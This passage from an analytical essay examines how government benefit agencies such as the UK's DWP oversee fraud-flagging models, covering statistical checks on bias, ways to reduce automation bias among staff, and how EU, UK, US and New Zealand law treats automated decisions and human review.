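DWP says that age is the only protected characteristic it could measure. Its assessment treats nationality as unprotected, although the Equality Act 2010 protects nationality as part of race. DWP asks claimants optional questions about other characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity, but too few of the people referred had answered for the department to use the results. Amnesty International told members of Parliament that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall. The researchers who studied American tax audits also lacked data on race, so they estimated the probability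 that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. DWP could try a similar method and check its estimates against the answers that some claimants did give.

### What a refusal doesn't show

All of these statistics count a refusal as proof that the referral was correct. Hiding the score also does not prevent mistakes that come from the file itself.

DWP's published figures would look the same if staff refused honest non-UK nationals because their documents looked unfamiliar, though there is no evidence that staff do this. For example, staff might review 1,000 referred requests from UK nationals, of which 200 are fraudulent, and 1,000 from non-UK nationals, of which 120 are fraudulent. If they refused all the fraudulent requests and also 74 honest ones from non-UK nationals, they would refuse 200 requests from UK nationals and 194 from non-UK nationals. The ratio of non-UK to UK refusals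 would be 0.97, which is what DWP reports, but the ratio for fraudulent requests would be 0.60.

DWP trains the model on the outcomes of earlier requests, so if staff wrongly refused those 74 people, a retrained model could learn to flag more people like them. To catch wrong refusals, someone who didn't make the original decisions has to review a sample of them.

### The department, its critics and the watchdog

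DWP concluded that the model raised minimal concern of discrimination and that continuing to use it was reasonable. Its main reasons were that a person reviews every referral, that the model finds fraud more efficiently than random checks, and that honest claimants whom it flags wait a median of only one extra day. That median would be the same if one in ten of them waited a fortnight. The department promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities, and later wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

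The direct savings are small. According to Schofield, over three years staff refused around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. He argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly. As evidence, he compared an estimate of £20 million to £85 million of fraud for 2021–22 with the later estimate of zero to £60 million, but the ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen.

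Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that these savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP did not tell him whether the savings exceed what it has spent on the model. If staff refuse at most 22% of flagged requests, as roughly estimated above, the department delays advances to at least 8,000 honest people a year while refusing about 2,300 requests. A day's delay is a minor harm compared with a false debt, but these people asked for an advance because they can't wait for their first payment.

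Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. The campaign group says the model scored around a million people in a year and that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret. The group also treats nationality and reported illness as stand-ins for ethnicity and disability, though DWP says they are not. The disparities show that the model targets some groups badly, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find out why. However, stopping the model could also have drawbacks if DWP went back to checking everyone in person before paying.

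The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans in Britain after Brexit, looked into the model and decided to take no further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that its staff visited DWP and were assured by classified information they saw there that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. The IMA was satisfied that the safeguards were effective and that Europeans with protected rights were at no greater risk of disadvantage.

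The public can't check this conclusion. Leaving nationality out of a model also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since Amsterdam's model left it out and still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The published figures put all non-UK nationals in one group, so they don't show whether the 2.27 figure applies to EU citizens.

### Hiding the score or explaining it

Hiding the score also withholds anything useful the model has found. The child protection teams in the previous sections apparently did better with a score because it summarised years of records they had little time to read. The retailer's fraud analysts worked faster with one. If the model flagged a claimant because the bank renumbered an old account, an employee who doesn't know the reason for the flag may never look at the account.

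The Dutch tax officials who checked childcare benefit were in a worse position than DWP's staff, because they knew that a score was high but not why.

Whether to hide the score or explain it depends largely on how often flags come from mistakes in the records. In the earlier example, an explanation did more good than harm only if such mistakes caused more than about 11% of the false flags. An agency with reliable records should probably hide the score, while one that relies on old or badly matched data may do better to show staff what to check.

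The agency may be able to do some of both. The screen could tell the employee to confirm with the bank when the claimant opened the account, without mentioning a score or presenting the account as suspicious. Control cases would need similar instructions, or staff would soon learn that only flagged cases have them. The agency could test whether staff can tell the two kinds of case apart by asking them to guess which are controls. If half of 200 cases are controls, guessing at random would give about 100 right answers, and 120 or more would be a strong sign that they can.

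A trial could compare these approaches. The agency would randomly assign flagged claims to three groups. Staff would see nothing about the model for the first group, an instruction to check a record for the second, and the score with its reasons for the third. Independent reviewers would then establish which claimants were honest. With 600 honest claimants in each group, the trial would probably detect a rise in wrong refusals from 10% to 15%.

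Hiding the model's output from an official only works if the official has other evidence to base the decision on. A hospital manager can't plan next Tuesday's beds without a forecast, and an epidemiologist can't investigate an outbreak alarm without seeing it.

### Deciding before seeing the output

An official can also record her own judgement before seeing the model's output. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), with people who judged defendants in invented criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before judging for themselves. The experiment on the prices of flats had a similar result. Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting a large mistake, but not when they had to estimate every price themselves first.

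Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this order and two other ways of making people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions. Some people had to decide first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion, and a third group saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

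Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an agency that lets its staff choose the design they like best may end up with the one that makes them least careful. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. The participants were volunteers with no queue to clear, and a caseworker who has to wait for a suggestion may use the time to answer email rather than think about the case.

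Deciding first takes longer, and the official may become attached to her answer. In the earlier example, the model was right in 90% of cases and the official in 80%, and they disagreed in 26 cases out of 100. If she always kept her first answer, the model would add nothing. If she looked for further evidence in those 26 cases and got 80% of them right, overall accuracy would rise to about 93%, higher than either alone. She would spend extra time on only about a quarter of the cases, and the agency would have a record of what she thought before the model could influence her.

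### A second reviewer

In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint found near the scene of the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody by the time Spanish police matched the print to another man. The later examiners knew that colleagues had already identified Mayfield, which made it harder for them to judge the print independently.

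Working in pairs doesn't necessarily help either. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks with automated aids. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong instructions from the system and to miss problems it hadn't flagged. Training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many problems.

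The value of a second reviewer depends on how independent she is. At an assumed error rate of 10%, one reviewer would wrongly refuse about 49 of the 485 honest people with flagged claims. If the agency refuses a claim only when two independent reviewers agree to refuse it, the number of wrongful refusals falls to about 5. If the second reviewer sees the first decision, copies it 80% of the time and decides independently otherwise, the number falls only to about 40.

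Requiring two refusals also lets more wrong claims through. If each reviewer recognises 90% of the 180 wrong claims, one reviewer stops 162, but only about 146 are stopped when both must refuse. The agency can save time by sending the second reviewer only the claims the first refused, about 210 files instead of 665. It should mix in some approved files so that the second reviewer can't assume her colleague refused the claim.

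Two reviewers who work separately will still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading file. In HMRC's child benefit checks, a second reviewer reading the same airline record would also have concluded that a claimant had never come home from Belfast. To avoid the mistake, the reviewer would have needed a different record, such as the payroll data.

### Reasons for agreeing

Agencies often ask officials to justify a decision only if it departs from the model, as Allegheny County and the Swedish employment service did for some recommendations. This can prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing the easier choice.

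Suppose an official can agree with a fraud flag in one click but must fill in a ten-minute form to override it. If she thinks clearing an honest claimant is worth 15 minutes of her time, she will fill in the form only when she is at least two-thirds sure the claimant is honest. If she has to fill in the same form for either decision, the form no longer affects which one she chooses.

For 665 flagged claims, that comes to about 111 hours of writing. A single sentence would take much less time, but it must name evidence other than the flag, such as "the landlord confirmed that the tenancy ended in March". An official who can't complete the sentence learns that she has no grounds for refusing the claim. Officials may paste in the same sentence every time, so the agency should count identical reasons and check a few against the files.

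In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that accountability helps, but the experiment didn't test a form that officials fill in for every case. In Sweden, researchers also used written reasons to see which kinds of override tended to turn out well. Without recorded reasons for agreeing, they couldn't do the same analysis for the recommendations that caseworkers accepted.

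### Planted test cases

Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The software alerts the screener if she misses it, and managers get a record of how often screeners notice the added images.

The false weapons may also keep screeners alert. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An official who sees very few wrong outputs may overlook them in the same way.

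To test its staff, a benefits agency could plant files in which it knows the claimant is honest and the flag is wrong. Old cases that later evidence settled beyond doubt are better than invented ones, which may contain details that give them away. Staff should know that the agency uses test cases, but not which ones. The agency also has to include some claims that really are wrong, or staff could do well on the test by approving everything.

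Planted cases measure teams better than individuals. If one official accepts 6 of 20 planted false flags, her true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so disciplining her for that result would be unfair. If a whole team accepts 120 of 400, the rate is 30%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. At half an hour each, those 400 files take 200 hours. Planted cases also measure only the kinds of mistake the agency thought to plant.

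### A monitoring scheme

An agency has to re-examine real decisions to find mistakes nobody anticipated. For example, its staff might review 8,000 flagged claims a year and refuse 2,500 of them. The agency would give experienced reviewers a random tenth of the refusals and a random twentieth of the approvals, without showing them the score or the first decision. These reviewers would have two hours for each claim instead of 30 minutes and could contact claimants, employers and banks.

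| First decision | Claims | Re-reviewed | Found to be wrong | Estimated wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2,500 | 250 | 60 | 600 |
| Approved | 5,500 | 275 | 11 | 220 |

The last column multiplies the false flags found among sampled refusals by ten and those found among sampled approvals by twenty. This gives an estimated 5,880 honest people among those flagged, of whom staff wrongly refused 600 and rightly approved 5,280. Staff therefore accepted about 10% of the false flags. Allowing for chance in the sample of refusals, the true figure is probably between 8% and 12%. Adding up the sampled cases without weighting them would give 19%.

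Harmful overrides are the 220 wrong claims that the model flagged but staff approved. They make up 4% of all approvals and about 10% of the 2,120 flagged claims that were wrong. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 11 cases. The agency can also correct its figure for the model's precision from 31%, which assumes every refusal was right, to about 27%.

Some control cases need the same treatment, because staff can also wrongly refuse or approve claims that the model didn't flag. The experienced reviewers can be wrong too, so the agency could have two of them review the same 50 files separately. If they disagree about ten, the agency should be much less confident about all of these estimates.

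The time staff spend on each case can show where mistakes come from. If staff accept 20% of false flags when they decide within five minutes and 7% when they take longer, they may be rushing, but the claims they decide quickly may also differ from the rest. The agency could test whether rushing is the cause by giving randomly chosen employees a shorter queue for a month.

The agency should calculate all of these rates for each group of claimants. A random sample of 250 refusals might include only 50 non-UK nationals. If reviewers found that 12 of them should have received the money, the rate would be 24%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way. Re-reviewing 200 refusals from this group would halve the margin. The agency can pick more cases from small groups, provided it weights them correctly in the overall figures. With these results, DWP could tell whether the 0.97 for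 non-UK nationals reflects equally reliable flags or unequal mistakes by its staff. The same checks would be useful for the model that, according to IBTimes UK, DWP is testing to select claims for Targeted Case Reviews.

The 525 re-reviews would take 1,050 hours a year, compared with 4,000 for the original reviews. The agency could then pay the 60 people identified as wrongly refused, but about 540 more would remain among the 2,250 refusals that nobody had re-examined, and checking all of those would take another 4,500 hours. Before it sees the results, the agency should decide what error rate would lead it to reopen all the remaining refusals.

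## What the law requires of explanations and human decisions

Few laws require an agency to re-examine its decisions or measure how often staff accept wrong flags. The test in most laws is whether a person took a real part in the decision, and the result can determine whether the claimant has a right to an explanation.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has such effects. The word "solely" is difficult to apply because an agency might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click a button to approve each automated decision.

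The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court handling the case saw a gap in the law. If that argument was right, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

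The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it, a phrase quoted by the National Law Review. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

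Hamburg's data protection regulator pointed out on the day of the ruling that many AI systems prepare decisions in the same way (DataGuidance's *Hamburg*). Polish job centres, where staff reportedly changed fewer than one profile in 100, would have struggled to show that a person was deciding. But a high rate of agreement alone doesn't prove that staff checked nothing. A court might also apply the ruling less strictly when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, because there is no gap between two organisations to close.

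An official who never sees the score can't draw on it. If this ruling applied to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), hiding the scores from officials would therefore help it show that people decide which advances to refuse.

The most important exception to Article 22 for governments allows automated decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example. A parliament can therefore allow an agency to automate fraud decisions completely, as long as the law protects the people affected.

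### What an explanation has to contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically rated her a poor risk. The agency told her the score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. One Austrian court found this insufficient. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert appointed by a second court said the agency should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

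The CJEU held that she could ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by datenschutz notizen. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, since most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

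For the benefit claim with a 20% risk, an explanation meant to help the claimant challenge the flag should probably mention both the new address and the new bank account, since either record could be wrong.

The GDPR guarantees information about a system's logic only for automated decisions. If a model flags a claimant and an official then carefully reviews and refuses the claim, the claimant may learn less about the model than someone whose claim was refused without human review.

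### Explanation and secrecy in fraud control

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this argument must disclose the secret to an authority or court, which then weighs it against the person's right to know (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)). Agencies that look for fraud have another reason for secrecy, because people who know what raises their score can avoid doing it.

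The district court in The Hague considered this argument in 2020, in a case about SyRI, a system that combined government records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to identify people worth investigating for fraud. The Dutch state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, saying that people could adapt their behaviour. The court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help, but it could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. Discrimination was a particular concern because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. The court didn't have to decide whether a flag was an automated decision, because being flagged already had a significant effect on someone's private life.

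British law gives agencies more discretion. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets government departments withhold a person's risk classification in systems that look for tax evasion or false claims on public money, to the extent that disclosing it would stop the system from working effectively.

Departments also have to describe their algorithms in a public register. The register had only 33 records in March 2025 and 125 a year later, 11 of which mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). The government admitted to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that some expected records were missing. The committee wants departments to be as open as they can without helping criminals. It also complained about legal limits on using data against fraud, such as a rule that stops the government from using a known fraudster's record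 as a warning sign.

A published record may leave out what a claimant most wants to know. The entry for the advances model, for example, withholds the model's features. Other documents reveal even less. In an online thread titled *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, welfare advisers discussing Targeted Case Reviews compared two DWP data protection assessments released under freedom of information law. DWP had blacked out one section completely in the first assessment, and in the second had left only the words that the advisers used as the thread's title.

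Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that in September 2025 the Public Law Project listed nine automated tools in welfare administration and rated six of them "low transparency". DWP also scores every housing benefit recipient and sends local authorities a list of people to review.

An agency has a reason to keep a fraud model's features secret, because a fraudster who learns that new bank accounts raise the score can use an old one. But he gains nothing useful from knowing how many flags were wrong, how long honest people waited, or how the results differed by age and nationality, so agencies could publish those figures.

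Explaining individual flags is riskier, since a gang that submits dozens of claims could use the reasons it receives to work out how the model scores them. But an agency can show a claimant the record that an official relied on, such as the date a bank account was opened, without saying how much it added to the score. An independent inspector could check what the agency withholds. Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority did something like this when it examined classified information about the advances model, but it published its conclusion without the evidence. An inspector could also publish the tests and error rates.

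### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems even when a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. They also include AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending ambulances, police or firefighters, or sorts emergency patients by urgency.

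The Act's list has no separate entry for benefit fraud, but it clearly covers a model that helps decide whether to stop someone's benefit. It also seems to cover a model that chooses which claims to check, because the purpose of the check is to decide whether the person should get the money. An agency might still argue that choosing claims to check doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. Tax audit models are more likely to fall outside the list, since the Act's preamble excludes AI that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category.

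A developer can also declare that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that no authority checks this self-assessment beforehand, and that people may rely too much on a system meant only to support them. However, the exemption never applies to AI that profiles individuals, so it should not cover a model that scores claimants on their personal circumstances.

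Demand and outbreak forecasts mostly fall outside these rules because forecasting 120 admissions or raising an alarm about 25 cases of salmonella doesn't involve evaluating any individual. Predicting the number of emergency calls is not high-risk, although ranking the calls is. Privacy law protects the patient records used to make a forecast but doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation of the forecast.

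The Act doesn't cover some harmful systems because its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's income averaging, for example. Laux and Ruschemeier think even SCHUFA's scoring is unlikely to qualify as AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, so this rule doesn't apply to benefits systems.

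Article 86 lets people ask the agency to explain the role of the AI in a decision that harms them and the main elements of that decision. This right applies even if an official made the decision, so it fills part of the gap in the GDPR. The explanation may contain little detail. An agency might meet the requirement by saying, "A model selected your claim for review, and an official refused it because your tenancy had ended," without explaining why the model selected the claim. Other laws can restrict the right.

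The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. They now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same list, so claimants will probably have to wait for it as well.

### Britain, the United States and New Zealand

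Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Automated decisions are generally lawful if the agency informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records.

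The Act does not say how much time or evidence a person needs for their involvement to be meaningful. A court could reasonably doubt, for example, that HMRC's staff were meaningfully involved when they suspended child benefit without first checking payroll records.

The older Social Security Act 1998 requires less. Its *Decisions and Appeals* part allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation, even if that officer has never seen the case. Counsel notes that claimants are still entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, and that they may be able to challenge a decision for discrimination or inadequate reasons.

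DWP used to tell the public that most decisions with a substantial effect on them had "meaningful input from staff". According to PublicTechnology's *DWP amends personal data guidance* (2023), it removed this statement in August 2023 but indicated that people's rights of review and appeal had not changed.

In the United States, the president's budget office sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees those decisions. Agencies have to test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. The memorandum dropped an earlier requirement that agencies notify people when AI contributed to a decision against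 them.

The American definition includes safety, so it might cover a veterans' hospital that set its staffing mainly by a demand forecast. But it binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover the tools that Michigan and Nevada use to check applications for food assistance, even though the federal government pays for most of the food.

In May 2026 New Zealand's parliament rushed through a law that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified parts of benefits law (1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026)). The government says automation will handle only straightforward decisions that need no discretion (*Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026)).

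The ministry's own rules are looser. Its automated decision-making standard, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), sets out what officials must do before "automating discretionary decisions" and includes machine learning in its definition of automation. In *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives*, the charity CCS Disability Action objects that the ministry itself decides what is straightforward.

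*Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the Ministry of Social Development's account of the bill, describes the first uses, which are simple. A computer will continue a benefit when the recipient confirms that the ministry's information is correct, and suspend it when the recipient doesn't answer. The ministry will normally give people at least 20 working days' notice, and will cancel most benefits after eight weeks without an answer. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power.

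*Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt*, from the public service union PSA, compares the law to Robodebt. Michigan's MiDAS is closer, because it also acted when people failed to reply. In New Zealand, someone who is in hospital when the letter arrives could lose a benefit before any employee notices.

The New Zealand standard has some good safeguards. A person has to review any decision that a claimant challenges, and must have the power to correct it and to look beyond the automated step. If fraud prevention rules out a full explanation, the ministry has to say what it is withholding and why.

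These laws treat a human reviewer differently:

| Rules | Do the safeguards for automated or AI-based decisions still apply if a person really decides? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, unless the decision draws strongly on the score |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| UK Act of 2025 | No, if the person's involvement is meaningful |
| US memorandum | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the decision |
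| New Zealand standard | No, if the person's involvement is substantial |

### Legislating against automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They doubt that the rule will achieve much, partly because it gives the wrong organisation the duty to make people aware of the bias. That duty falls on the developer, who controls the screen and the instructions and may decide that a warning in the manual is enough. The agency controls the workload, training and deadlines, which also affect how carefully people check. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the agency's duty to provide training and support should include awareness of the bias, but the Act doesn't say so.

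The awareness rule is also hard to enforce, because a single decision rarely proves that someone relied too much on a model. Suppose an official wrongly refuses 10% of honest claimants on her own and 15% when she sees a score. The score then accounts for a third of her wrongful refusals, but nobody can tell which ones. People sometimes also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at how staff were trained or how quickly they made decisions.

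A warning can also make people too skeptical, so that they reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this mistake because it leaves power with people. They propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They think it would be best to test each oversight arrangement, but lawmakers are unlikely to require this for every high-risk system because of the cost.

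The cost of re-reviewing a random sample of decisions seems reasonable for large benefit systems. A law could require agencies to publish the share of wrong flags that their staff accept. That requirement would be much easier to enforce than a duty to be aware, because nobody would have to prove what an official was thinking.

### Should the law require human oversight?

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms look respectable. An agency can answer criticism of its model by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official may take the blame for choices made by managers and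 developers.

Under New Zealand's standard, if the ministry can't sufficiently reduce the bias in an automated process, it has to add substantial human involvement, and the decision then no longer counts as automated. But adding a person doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. If a model wrongly flags 10% of honest people in one group and 5% in another, and officials clear half of the wrong flags in both, they will wrongly refuse 5% of honest people in the first group and 2.5% in the second. Honest people in the first group are still twice as likely to be refused. To remove the gap, officials would have to clear 75% of the wrong flags in the first group while still clearing half in the second.

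Green wants agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the algorithm. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, but it could delay useful tools, since good trials are slow and expensive. His view of people's abilities is also too pessimistic for some settings. The call workers in Allegheny County noticed many miscalculated scores, and the child protection teams in the randomised trial used a score to make better decisions.

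*Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons for involving people: they may correct errors, they can be held responsible, and they can respond to circumstances with empathy. The paper acknowledges that reviewers may rely too much on the system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it.

The first reason depends on evidence that reviewers correct errors. The second is stronger, since a court can't question a model or make it pay compensation. But responsibility should rest with the managers who set the threshold and the workload as well as the official who signs the letter. The third matters most when the relevant facts aren't in the data. A claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital needs someone who can consider her explanation and has the authority to restore her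 payments.

The duty is worth keeping as a minimum. Abolishing it would not remove faulty models, and Michigan's false fraud findings show what can happen when nobody has to check the evidence first. An agency should still have to show separately how many mistakes its model makes and how many its staff correct.
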